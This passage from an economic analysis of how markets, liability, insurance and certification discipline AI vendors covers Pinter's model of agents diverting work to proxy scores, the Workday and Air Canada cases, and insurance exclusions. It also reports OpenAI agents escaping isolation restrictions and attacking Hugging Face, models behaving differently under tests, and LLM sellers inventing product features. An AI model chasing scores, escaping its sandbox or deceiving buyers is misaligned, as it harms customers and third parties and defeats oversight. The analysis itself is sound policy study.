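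- **Employees.** The public evidence is thin. One unnamed former employee told Forlini that his friends at the company had stopped talking about the incident and had probably been told to.
- **The company's own policy.** OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards both because of the incident and because of what its next model, Astra, could do, so it might have slowed down somewhat anyway.

OpenAI changed its procedures within weeks, but the evidence that customers made it do so is weak. By 21 July nearly everyone knew about the failure and who had caused it, so n and a in the market's formula were close to 1. But s, the chance that a customer would leave, seems to have stayed close to zero.

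### When agents prefer a score to profits

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, cites the Hugging Face attack as a reminder that one company's agents can harm others. In a paper dated November 2026, he models a form of discipline in which prices act directly on the agent, so no customer has to leave a vendor.

Each firm in the model has a fixed amount of AI capacity, A. Its agent diverts an amount b from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as chasing a test score, and chooses b to maximise

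m × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b / b₀)

Π is the firm's profit, which grows with useful work. The second term is the proxy score, the agent's reward for the unauthorised task, and ψ is the weight the agent gives it. The constant b₀ sets how quickly extra diversion stops adding to the score. Here m is the share of profit the firm expects to keep, given the risk of a disaster that could hit every firm at once. If the disaster has probability q and leaves a fraction ρ of income, m is 1 − (1 − ρ) × q.

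An agent that diverts some capacity stops where

m × Π′(A − b) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The left side is the profit lost by diverting one more unit, and the right side is the gain in score. The left side rises as diversion spreads because prices change. If every agent does less useful work, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. The useful AI work that remains becomes more profitable, so each agent diverts less than it would have at the old wage.

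The common disaster has the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that it becomes more likely as diversion rises across the economy, and that it destroys business income but leaves the agent's score intact. An agent that expects a disaster therefore has less reason to do useful work. Agents divert more when they expect more diversion across the economy, so an expectation of either little or a lot of diversion can prove correct.

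In Pinter's illustration the disaster would destroy 99% of output, and the same agents can end up in either of two stable outcomes:

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of the disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Expected share of profit kept | 86% | 2% |

A third outcome, at 35% diversion, is unstable because a small error in what agents expect grows until they reach one of the other two outcomes.

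A smaller disaster removes the bad outcome. Pinter proves that only one outcome is possible if

ξ × (1 − ρ) × (A + b₀) / (4 × (1 − γ)) < 1

where ξ is how sharply diversion raises the risk and γ is how strongly output depends on useful AI work. With his figures the left side is about 1.7. If the disaster destroyed half of output instead of 99%, it would be about 0.86, and the only outcome left would have agents diverting about 2% of capacity. Limiting the damage here does more than reduce the loss when disaster strikes. It keeps the agents' interest in profits strong enough to restrain them beforehand.

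A survivable loss can improve behaviour for a while. In another version of the model, a disaster that destroys 20% of income leaves firms with less AI capacity. Useful work becomes scarcer and more valuable, and the chance of another disaster falls from 4.88% to 2.97%. That chance rises again as firms rebuild.

Firms can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests. In the model, verification of intensity s reduces the agent's weight on the score to ψ × e^(−s), and its cost rises with the square of s. Based on Pinter's illustration, cutting the weight by a little over a quarter would leave zero diversion as the only possible outcome. Without the common disaster, firms would buy slightly too much verification, because each firm overlooks how everyone's verification raises wages. With the disaster, each firm also overlooks how its own verification makes others safer. Pinter finds that either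 effect can be larger, so firms may buy too much or too little.

The same oversight affects how much AI capacity firms install. Each investor takes the risk of disaster as given, although investors together create it. In one example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when people would be best off with about 0.86. In a version with two industries, however, expanding AI in one can reduce diversion in the other and leave people better off, so the model doesn't imply that less AI is always safer.

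Pinter asked four language models for realistic estimates, three times each. Their central answers gave a single outcome, with agents diverting between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and a chance of disaster between 0.1% and 1.3%. This is weak evidence because, as Pinter says, the low diversion is largely an input that the models estimated themselves. He also couldn't verify which versions of the models had answered. The answers cluster by model. Claude and GPT put diversion without the disaster at about 1% to 2% every time, while Gemini and Grok put it at 4% to 6.5%, so the twelve answers are closer to four separate estimates. Two of the models' pessimistic scenarios put the chance of disaster at about 68% and 83%.

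In the model, firms also cannot switch to an AI provider whose agents divert less, though market discipline depends on that choice. Pinter suggests adding this option, and asks whether collusion among AI agents would weaken the discipline it creates and how weaknesses shared by several providers would affect the risk of a common disaster.

### How large one incident can get

The damage from one incident depends on how fast an agent does harm, how many copies of it make the same mistake, and how long they run before someone stops them. It also depends on what they can reach and how much of the damage people can undo. Roughly,

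D = min(V, c × v × t) × (1 − u)

V is the value of everything the copies can reach, c is the number of copies, v is the damage each copy does per hour, t is the number of hours before someone stops them, and u is the share of the damage that people can reverse.

Autonomy raises t because nobody is watching each step, and wider access raises V. In the PocketOS accident, the damage took only nine seconds, so no supervisor could have stepped in. The agent could also reach the backups, so u was low. At OpenAI, agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the company's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

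Suppose an airline's booking agent, after an update, starts overpaying refunds by $520 each. It handles 200 cancellations an hour, and nobody notices for a weekend of 48 hours. The airline loses about $5 million. It could have reduced this in several ways:

| Safeguard | Loss over the weekend |
|---|---|
| None | $4,992,000 |
| Refunds capped at $100,000 a day in total | $200,000 |
| Update applied to 1% of cancellations first | $49,920 |
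| The same staged rollout, with 80% of payments recoverable | $9,984 |

A loss of $10,000 is one the airline can learn from. It will complain to its vendor, and perhaps leave, without anyone going bankrupt.

Staged rollout works best for catching frequent faults. At two cancellations an hour, a week's trial covers 336 cancellations, so a fault that occurs once in 100,000 has about a 0.3% chance of appearing. Some faults also appear only when many agents interact. A trial with ten agents might never have shown what 1,200 could do once they found one another's messages.

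Limits can apply to an agent's computing as well as its spending. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove the incident, and that some grew more reckless the longer they worked on tasks that seemed impossible. A cap on reasoning would have stopped many of them earlier, though it would also stop agents that were close to an honest solution.

These limits get harder to enforce as agents become more capable. V is supposed to include only what the agent has permission to touch, but OpenAI's agents broke through restrictions meant to isolate them, and did so again on the day the company finished rebuilding the system they had exploited. For a capable agent, V also includes whatever it can break into. Some damage also can't be reversed, such as a data leak.

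Buyers can do more to limit the damage from a failure than to improve honesty or accuracy, because they can check for safeguards such as a spending cap, an approval step or an undo button before paying. These features are closer to search goods than credence goods, so vendors can compete on them openly. Most of the changes Replit announced after the database deletion were safeguards of this kind.

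But customers also pay for access, because an agent that can do more on its own is more useful. In the week OpenAI published its account, Info-Tech reported that Anthropic had made a browser agent that works inside users' signed-in accounts available on every paid plan, and that OpenAI had added similar browser actions and tasks that start automatically when an email arrives. As safeguards, Anthropic's system checks each action automatically, and OpenAI's asks for confirmation before consequential steps. But an airline has much more reason to pay for a limit that protects its own refunds than for one that protects a stranger's servers.

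## When the buyer does not bear the harm

When an AI product fails, the harm may fall on someone other than the buyer, such as a stranger whose servers an agent attacks. Market discipline works best when the buyer is the one harmed, because she can then take her money elsewhere.

Let H be the harm that a precaution would prevent on average, and t the share of it that returns to the adopter. An adopter that counts only its own costs will pay for the precaution if

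k ≤ t × H

where k is what the precaution costs, such as a higher price for a more careful product or the staff time spent checking its work.

Suppose a company uses a coding agent on its own billing program, and the agent's bugs cost it $200,000 a year. The company bears all of the harm, so t is 1 and it would pay up to $200,000 to eliminate the bugs. The same company screens job applicants with software that wrongly rejects 50 qualified people a year, each of whom loses $4,000 in wages before finding other work. H is again $200,000, but the company hires people who are almost as good, which costs it perhaps $2,000. So t is 0.01, and the company will pay at most $2,000 for software that rejects nobody by mistake. Someone else gets each job, so society loses less than $200,000, but software that keeps rejecting the same kind of person can do those people lasting damage.

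Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of an unsafe vehicle that injures pedestrians and other drivers as well as its own passengers. The paper predicts that companies will spend too little on safety unless they face lost revenue, a damaged reputation, fines or lawsuits for the harm.

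An adopter can even profit from the harm, which makes t negative. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses a $2,000 claim. If 10% of patients appeal and win, and each appeal costs the insurer another $300, a wrong refusal saves it $2,000 and costs it $230 on average. Unless policyholders leave, the insurer has no reason to look for more accurate software. If every patient appealed and won, it would lose $300 on each wrong refusal.

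A system can also harm outsiders while doing what its user intended. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, warn that an agent may put its user's aims ahead of the interests of other people, including the user's customers. Buyers won't punish a vendor for that, and some may pay extra for it.

### Applicants who never chose the software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting software and that every employer rejected him. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he began to suspect that a machine was making the decisions when a rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California. Workday sells its software to employers, and Mobley could avoid it only by not applying to them.

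Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) points out that most lawsuits over hiring target the employer. This case tests whether applicants can hold the vendor liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026 she let most of an expanded complaint go ahead, including claims under California law from people who applied for jobs in other states. She has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

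On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), one of its two filings opposes nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. The other asks her to break up a group she provisionally approved in May 2025, which has more than 15,000 people alleging age discrimination. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says each employer chooses which features to switch on and whom to reject.

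Workday also argues that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reason not to assume that the AI caused every rejection. But nearly everyone who joins such a lawsuit has been rejected, so their accounts can't show whether the features made rejection more likely. Testing that would require data on everyone who applied, and Workday says the data the applicants' expert received did not include ages.

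How much of the harm Workday could have to pay for depends heavily on whether the applicants can sue together. Suppose each had lost $4,000 and a case cost $100,000 to bring. Nobody would sue alone, but 15,000 such claims would be worth $60 million together. The applicants told the court in September that individual lawsuits would be unrealistic because of their cost and complexity, according to Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026). Workday wants Lin to dismiss the claims of those who joined the age group but leave each of them free to sue alone, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley first sued.

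If Workday wins, applicants can still sue employers, though few have done so over AI tools. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* cites experts who think many applicants don't know that employers use them. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent cases which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether it used AI. Some lawmakers are trying to hold employers responsible for their software. A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Successful claims against either Workday or employers would give vendors more reason to fix biased software. Workday would bear the cost of a claim against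 it directly, but a claim against an employer would affect the vendor only if the employer complained, demanded compensation or switched vendors.

### A passenger and a chatbot

Customers are in a better position than job applicants, because they have a contract with the adopter and can take their business elsewhere. But they don't choose the adopter's AI, and the adopter may not suffer when the AI misleads them.

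In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and back for C$845.38, then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. It had stated this policy correctly on another page of its website.

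Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 (C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees). The airline had also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant part. A company that did so might have avoided paying.

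Air Canada paid as the adopter, and the decision doesn't mention who built the chatbot. An outside vendor, if there was one, would bear the loss only if Air Canada passed it on. An airline can do that much more easily than a passenger can, because it knows which product it bought and may spend enough for the vendor to want to keep its business.

The order compensated Moffatt but did not punish the airline, so it puts little pressure on the airline unless many misled passengers claim. Suppose the chatbot misled 100 passengers by the same amount and only one went to the tribunal. The passengers would have lost about C$65,000 between them and the airline would have paid C$812, so t would be about 0.012. Moffatt had no lawyer, exchanged emails with the airline for months, and got the order 15 months after the flights. Most people would probably have given up. The chatbot's mistake also got the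 airline a sale, because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at the full price.

The publicity may have hurt Air Canada more than the award did. The *Washington Post* and other newspapers covered the case, and an article in *Business Law Today* used it to remind companies that they remain liable for what their AI tools do, though it noted that the decision did not come from a court. A company that reads about the case may check its own chatbot before a customer sues.

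### Colleagues who repair the work

When a company buys AI for its own staff, bad work harms the company as a whole but may not harm the manager who chose the tool. Suppose a marketing manager buys a writing assistant that saves each of her five writers 10 hours a month, and the sales team then spends 60 hours a month correcting what the writers send. The company loses 10 hours a month, but the manager sees 50 hours saved and renews the subscription.

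Researchers at BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. In September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month, and that each case took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. BetterUp estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers.

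BetterUp, a training and coaching company that helped run the study (Coacci, *Fortune*, 2025), may gain business when employers worry about how their staff use AI. The study's figures also rest on people's estimates of their own time, which can be badly wrong, as METR's trial with software developers showed.

The headline cost also includes time that people would have spent fixing poor work anyway. Alex Liebscher, a scientist at BetterUp, told the accountancy magazine AB that each case took about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. On that basis, AI accounts for about $32 of the $186, or about $1.5 million of the $9 million. This estimate is probably too low, because AI also makes poor work quicker to produce, so people may send more of it.

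The Decoder reported that 40% of workslop came from co-workers, 18% went from staff to their managers, and 16% went from managers to their staff. Workslop sent down by managers is therefore only a small part of the problem. More than half of the employees admitted sending workslop at least some of the time, so many people probably both send and receive it. These figures cover only who sent the work, and a manager may have chosen the tool in any of these cases.

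When an AI tool saves one employee time but makes more work for another, the company's owners have a reason to fix the problem because they pay for both employees' hours. They can ask the sales team about the writing assistant before the marketing manager renews it, or charge her budget for the time the team spends fixing its output. The same problem arises in code review, where a developer saves time by submitting AI-written code and a colleague spends more time checking it. Software companies already record how long reviews take, so this extra time is easier to find than hours spent rewriting a colleague's slides. No one has the same reason to add up the losses of an employer's rejected applicants.

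### Harm that is spread out, late or hard to trace

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats harm to third parties as a market failure, because a company's development costs do not reflect all the harm its product does to society. Its example is AI that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the seller does not bear.

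Harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace has a low t. If a faulty pricing tool overcharges 100,000 people by $20 each, they lose $2 million, but hardly anyone will go to court over $20. If the cost returns to the company two years later, and the company values next month's dollar at 90 cents today, as in the earlier examples, it counts that cost at only about 8% of its full amount. And if the victims cannot tell who overcharged them, the company may not pay at all.

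These effects multiply. Suppose 10% of the harm leads to complaints or claims, 30% of those identify the right company, and the company gives a cost that arrives two years later only 8% of its full weight. Then t is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.0024, and the company would pay at most about $4,800 to prevent a $2 million harm.

Courts could raise that figure, but Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims can already sue, but like buyers, they have trouble tracing harm to its source, and companies don't fully disclose how they manage risks. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty.

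A government can sue on behalf of people who would not sue for themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading public statements about safety. If California wins, OpenAI may have to pay for risks it imposed on people who had no say in its tests. Its customers showed little sign of making it do so.

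### How far goodwill goes

An optimist could reply that adopters depend on the goodwill of the people they affect. An airline needs passengers, a hospital needs patients and an employer needs applicants, so treating these people badly costs the adopter money even if nobody sues.

Moffatt's case gives a rough idea of what one passenger's goodwill is worth to an airline. Before the tribunal's decision, Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had used "misleading words", said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, and offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill. One customer's complaint was therefore enough to get the airline to promise a fix. But the coupon covered less than a third of the loss, and Air Canada offered it only after Moffatt pursued the airline with a screenshot of the conversation.

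Job applicants seem to have less influence. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* cites a Pew survey in which two-thirds of Americans said they didn't want to apply for jobs through AI, and a HireVue report that seven in ten companies use AI in HR and recruitment. HireVue sells hiring software and may gain from making it look popular. Even so, the public's dislike has not stopped employers from using these tools widely. An applicant who refuses one employer's software may meet the same software at the next, and most people who need a job can't be selective.

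Goodwill can still matter to an employer whose applicants are also its customers. Suppose a supermarket chain rejects 10,000 applicants a year, half of them shop there, and each shopper brings in $200 of profit a year. If 5% of these shoppers go elsewhere after a rejection, the chain loses $50,000 a year. That gives the chain a real incentive to avoid upsetting applicants, but they resent correct rejections too and usually can't tell them from mistaken ones. The chain can therefore win back some of these shoppers by writing kinder emails, without making its software more accurate. Mobley became suspicious because of the hour a rejection arrived, and an employer could remove that clue by sending its emails during office hours.

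Goodwill therefore protects people best when they deal with the adopter repeatedly, can easily go elsewhere, and can see that it has wronged them. All three conditions hold when a private clinic loses a patient's test results and another clinic is nearby. A company trying to hire scarce engineers also has reason to treat them well, though an engineer whom its software wrongly rejects may never find out why.

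More capable agents could make these conditions rarer. An agent that negotiates prices, posts messages or searches other companies' systems will affect many people who have never dealt with its user and so have no business to withdraw. AI could also help the people it harms. If an assistant made it so easy to file a claim that 40 of the 100 misled passengers did so, the airline's share of the harm would rise from about 1% to about 50%. That would help passengers more than job applicants, because passengers can compare what a chatbot told them with what they paid, while applicants may not know that software rejected them.

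## Third parties that supply what buyers lack

Someone buying a used car can pay a mechanic to look at it first. Markets where quality is hard to see often develop intermediaries like this, and several kinds could help the buyers and bearers of AI:

| Third party | What is missing without it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tester or certifier | The ability to judge the work | Tests products and publishes the results |
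| Incident investigator | Knowledge of which company caused a failure | Examines the records afterwards |
| Insurer | Money to cover a large loss, or a reason to prevent harm to outsiders | Pays for the harm, and can charge careless companies more beforehand |
| Marketplace with ratings | A history of dealing with the seller | Pools many customers' experiences |

Buyers rarely hire investigators, because a loss like a wrong $520 refund doesn't justify the expense and most of the benefit goes to the vendor's other customers. METR and Redwood Research could study the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI asked them to. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where reporting incidents is compulsory. The United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose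 models to report serious incidents, but enforcement is less mature than in aviation.

Insurers have a reason to investigate because they pay the claims. But they want to reduce what they pay, which isn't always the same as reducing harm. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden.

### How a premium rewards care

Suppose a company sells a booking agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, for which the company would have to pay. An insurer that covers the whole loss pays out $100,000 a year on average. It charges more than that to cover its own costs and make a profit. Trout puts the usual target at paying out 40–60% of premiums in claims. With p as the chance of the loss, H as its size and ℓ as the share paid out,

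premium = p × H / ℓ

At a share of 50%, the premium is $200,000. If the company halves the chance of the loss by first testing updates on a few customers, the premium should fall to $100,000. The company then saves money every year, whereas without insurance its only reward would be a lower chance of the loss. Trout thinks this matters especially for young technology companies, whose founders tend to be overconfident about rare disasters.

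Insurance can also restore a company's incentive to prevent harm that it is too small to pay for. Suppose a vendor worth $20 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. Without insurance it would lose only $200,000 a year on average, while full cover would cost $2 million. The premium would give it a reason to prevent the whole harm, but it won't buy the policy unless the law requires it to.

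Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the customer pay part of each loss, inspecting the customer's work, and refusing cover to companies that don't take certain precautions. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power stations, employs engineers to inspect them and bases its premiums partly on the findings. One American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer.

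According to Trout, insurance against frequent, small-scale pollution has sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, seems to have made them safer. Insurers probably supervise more closely when a single accident could cost them a great deal.

An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a company and at what price, can easily find out how large an AI vendor is and which industries it serves. Learning how likely the vendor's model is to misbehave is much harder. If the premium depends only on size and industry, a careful vendor pays the same as a careless one of the same size serving the same industries. The expense may lead both to sell less widely, but neither can lower its premium by taking more care.

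Underwriters can do more by setting conditions. Some cyber insurers require customers to use two-factor authentication, and an AI insurer could require spending caps or defences against text that tricks an agent into obeying an attacker. But buyers can check most of these safeguards themselves. Both underwriters and buyers will find it much harder to tell whether a system truthfully reports what it did.

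### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and the chance that it pays more than $20 million in a given year is less than 1 in 500. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and their only risk is a 1% chance each year of a fault that hits them all. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs. If it collects $20 million a year in premiums, it needs 50 years to save $1 billion, even with no other costs.

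Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same distinction to the *Financial Times*, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. He thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company but couldn't easily price a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once. So when vendors share models and errors, AI becomes harder to insure as well as harder to compare.

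Insurers cap what they pay for any single underlying error, however many people sue over it. Trout adds that nearly all policies exclude war, nuclear accidents and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

During 2026, insurers also began to exclude more ordinary AI risks. A unit of the data company Verisk, known as ISO, writes the standard wording that most American business insurers use. In January it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

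| Form | Harm from generative AI that the policy no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, which matters because AI systems can produce false statements. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google, alleging that an AI summary in Google's search results contained a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. A small business whose chatbot produced a similar claim might now have to pay the damages itself.

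By September, the exclusions were on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes. The insurer WR Berkley has proposed excluding claims over any "actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG asked for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Many other policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a warning that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. American courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour.

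When an insurer excludes AI accidents from a policy, the adopter has to pay for them itself, which gives it more reason to choose a careful vendor. But the insurer then has no reason to check the adopter's AI precautions, and someone the adopter harms may recover nothing if it can't pay. Insurers probably did little checking under older policies that covered AI without mentioning it. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes insurers moving some AI risks into separate cover, often with lower limits and special conditions. An insurer that sells AI cover separately has to ask about a customer's AI, and it needs that information to charge careful customers less.

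### Compulsory cover for the worst accidents

Trout argues that insurance can do the most good for rare disasters that harm outsiders, where customers exert the least pressure. He thinks market forces already do much to prevent harm from faulty products to their own buyers, so insurers could add little there.

He thinks a badly designed law would require many AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it, and would learn to price the rest only as claims came in. The largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, so no outsider would examine them.

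Trout would instead require only the few developers of the most advanced models to buy insurance, only against named catastrophes, and for around $2 billion or more. They could not insure through their own subsidiaries. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual premium of 6–10% of the amount insured, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber policies. At that rate, $200 million of cover would cost $12–20 million a year. He expects that nobody would sell cover above about $500 million.

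He proposes that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to insist that the others take care. All of them would also benefit from safety research that none would fund alone. If the developers refused, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly. American nuclear operators formed a mutual, but only after the Three Mile Island accident.

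Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concedes that insurance has several weaknesses. Commercial coverage is limited to about $20 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay themselves, so it would barely change how much they have to lose. If the law punishes only companies that fall below normal industry practice, a single insurer for the whole industry may prefer to keep that practice undemanding. Insurers also care only about harm that someone can sue over, so insurance does little about harm that is spread thinly, appears decades later or has no clear cause.

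### Certificates and who pays for them

Testing is expensive for one buyer, but many buyers can split the cost. If a thorough evaluation of a legal assistant costs $500,000, 1,000 law firms could each pay $500, less than the $800 a lawyer in the earlier example spends checking one memo.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certifiers to do this work. They compared ten existing schemes, including the EU's AI Act, international standards and company toolkits, and rated only one, the Swiss-developed Digital Trust Label, as giving buyers a strong signal. They found that none of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it affects. Their model is SOC 2, an audit of how well a company protects customers' data. No law made it compulsory, but large buyers began to demand it and suppliers had to comply. The same could happen with AI if buyers care enough. They accept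 that buyers often choose on price, convenience or brand, so they want certificates built into purchasing rules and insurance prices.

They say that certifiers should have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, but not who should pay them. Each law firm would rather read the results than help pay for them, so the bill tends to fall on the vendor. That arrangement failed badly at the credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the companies that issue bonds have paid the main agencies to rate them, so an agency that is too strict can lose business to a more lenient rival. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to huge numbers of securities based on risky mortgages. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006, according to the US commission that investigated the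 crisis.

An AI vendor could shop around in the same way. Suppose each certifier independently has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad product. A vendor that takes a bad product to five certifiers and mentions only those that pass it has a 67% chance of getting a certificate. A public register of every test, including failures, would remove much of this advantage. Regulators could also collect a fee from all vendors and assign the certifiers themselves.

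An insurer has a better incentive to judge products accurately than a certifier paid by the vendor, because the insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous product. In the United States, car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. But an insurer that excludes AI claims loses nothing by misjudging an AI product.

### When the certified product changes

A certificate describes the product the certifier tested. Suppose a vendor updates its assistant every month, and each update has a 5% chance of breaking something the certificate covers. A year after the test, there is a 54% chance that the certificate is still accurate. If the vendor doesn't announce the updates, neither the certifier nor the buyer knows when to test again. Abraham and Bucknall found that vendors give buyers no way to check that they are using the tested model.

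A certificate could expire whenever the product changes, but twelve full evaluations a year would cost $6 million in this example. The certifier could instead rerun a fixed set of automatic tests after each update and do the full evaluation once a year, which would cost less. The vendor might then learn to pass those tests, so the certifier would have to keep some of them secret.

A certifier could also approve the vendor's procedure for testing updates, which changes less often than the product. But a sound procedure can still miss a fault, as Anthropic's did with Claude Code in 2026, and a certificate for the procedure might have remained valid throughout.

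Testing also gets harder as models improve, because they get better at recognising tests and may behave differently during them. Certifiers therefore need evidence from ordinary use, such as logs and incident reports, which usually only the vendor or adopter can supply.

### Pledges and laws in 2026

Several American measures from 2026 would give outsiders more access to AI companies, but most of them don't oblige a company to do anything:

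| Measure | What it provides | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company | No |
| White House accord | Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No, it is voluntary and unenforceable |
| Connecticut's HB 5222 | A pilot programme for independent organisations that check AI systems against the state's objectives | It is law, but only a pilot |
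| California's register | A list of AI auditors | A list alone obliges no one to hire an auditor |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Yes, from 2028 |

Embedded evaluators could be the most useful for judging behaviour, because they could see updates as the company makes them, while an annual auditor might not see an update until eleven months later. But a company that has only promised access can withdraw it when the findings become embarrassing. It can't withdraw from a compulsory audit, though if it chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has an incentive to be lenient, as credit rating agencies do when issuers pay them.

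### Ratings built on unreliable complaints

A marketplace can't test every product either, but it can see complaints from thousands of customers. Under the penalty that Yang and colleagues designed for their simulated marketplace, a seller's reputation falls by

P = c × (1 + λ × r) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the seller's complaint rate, r is its current reputation from 0 to 1, and c is the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ exempts the normal level of mistaken complaints from the penalty, and λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers.

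In the simulation, mistaken complaints ran at about 5% and the penalty threshold, τ, was 7.5%, so an honest seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. A dishonest seller with a 20% complaint rate is penalized for the 12.5 points above the threshold. The penalty also grows with reputation, at a rate set by λ. With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero.

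The marketplace can estimate the threshold τ without knowing who is lying. As long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group, their complaint rates cluster near the bottom, and the marketplace sets τ a little above that cluster. It can't learn λ from complaints this way, so Yang and colleagues set λ by assuming how much less carefully buyers check trusted sellers.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a simple penalty proportional to complaints and 96% under three established reputation rules. Buyers also did better under it than under any of the alternatives, partly because sellers with low ratings sold less. Without the reminder to reconsider what had lost them sales, the penalty barely changed what the language models wrote. With the reminder, the share of added features that were false settled at about 20% for Meta's Llama and 16% for Google's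 Gemma, the two models that had lied most.

A seller can beat the rule by lying rarely enough to stay under the threshold. In the worst case that Yang and colleagues calculated, such a seller misled 2.3% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. If misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, the rule stops working.

This limits its use for AI services. A marketplace could use it for booking agents that pay the wrong refunds, since many of those errors show up in the accounts. It would do little about a legal assistant that omits a useful case or a chatbot that flatters people, because their users may be satisfied. Replacing human buyers with AI ones doesn't necessarily help either. When Yang and colleagues gave four language models a choice between an honest listing and one with invented features, the models chose the dishonest listing about 80%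 of the time or more.

### Where market feedback becomes regulation

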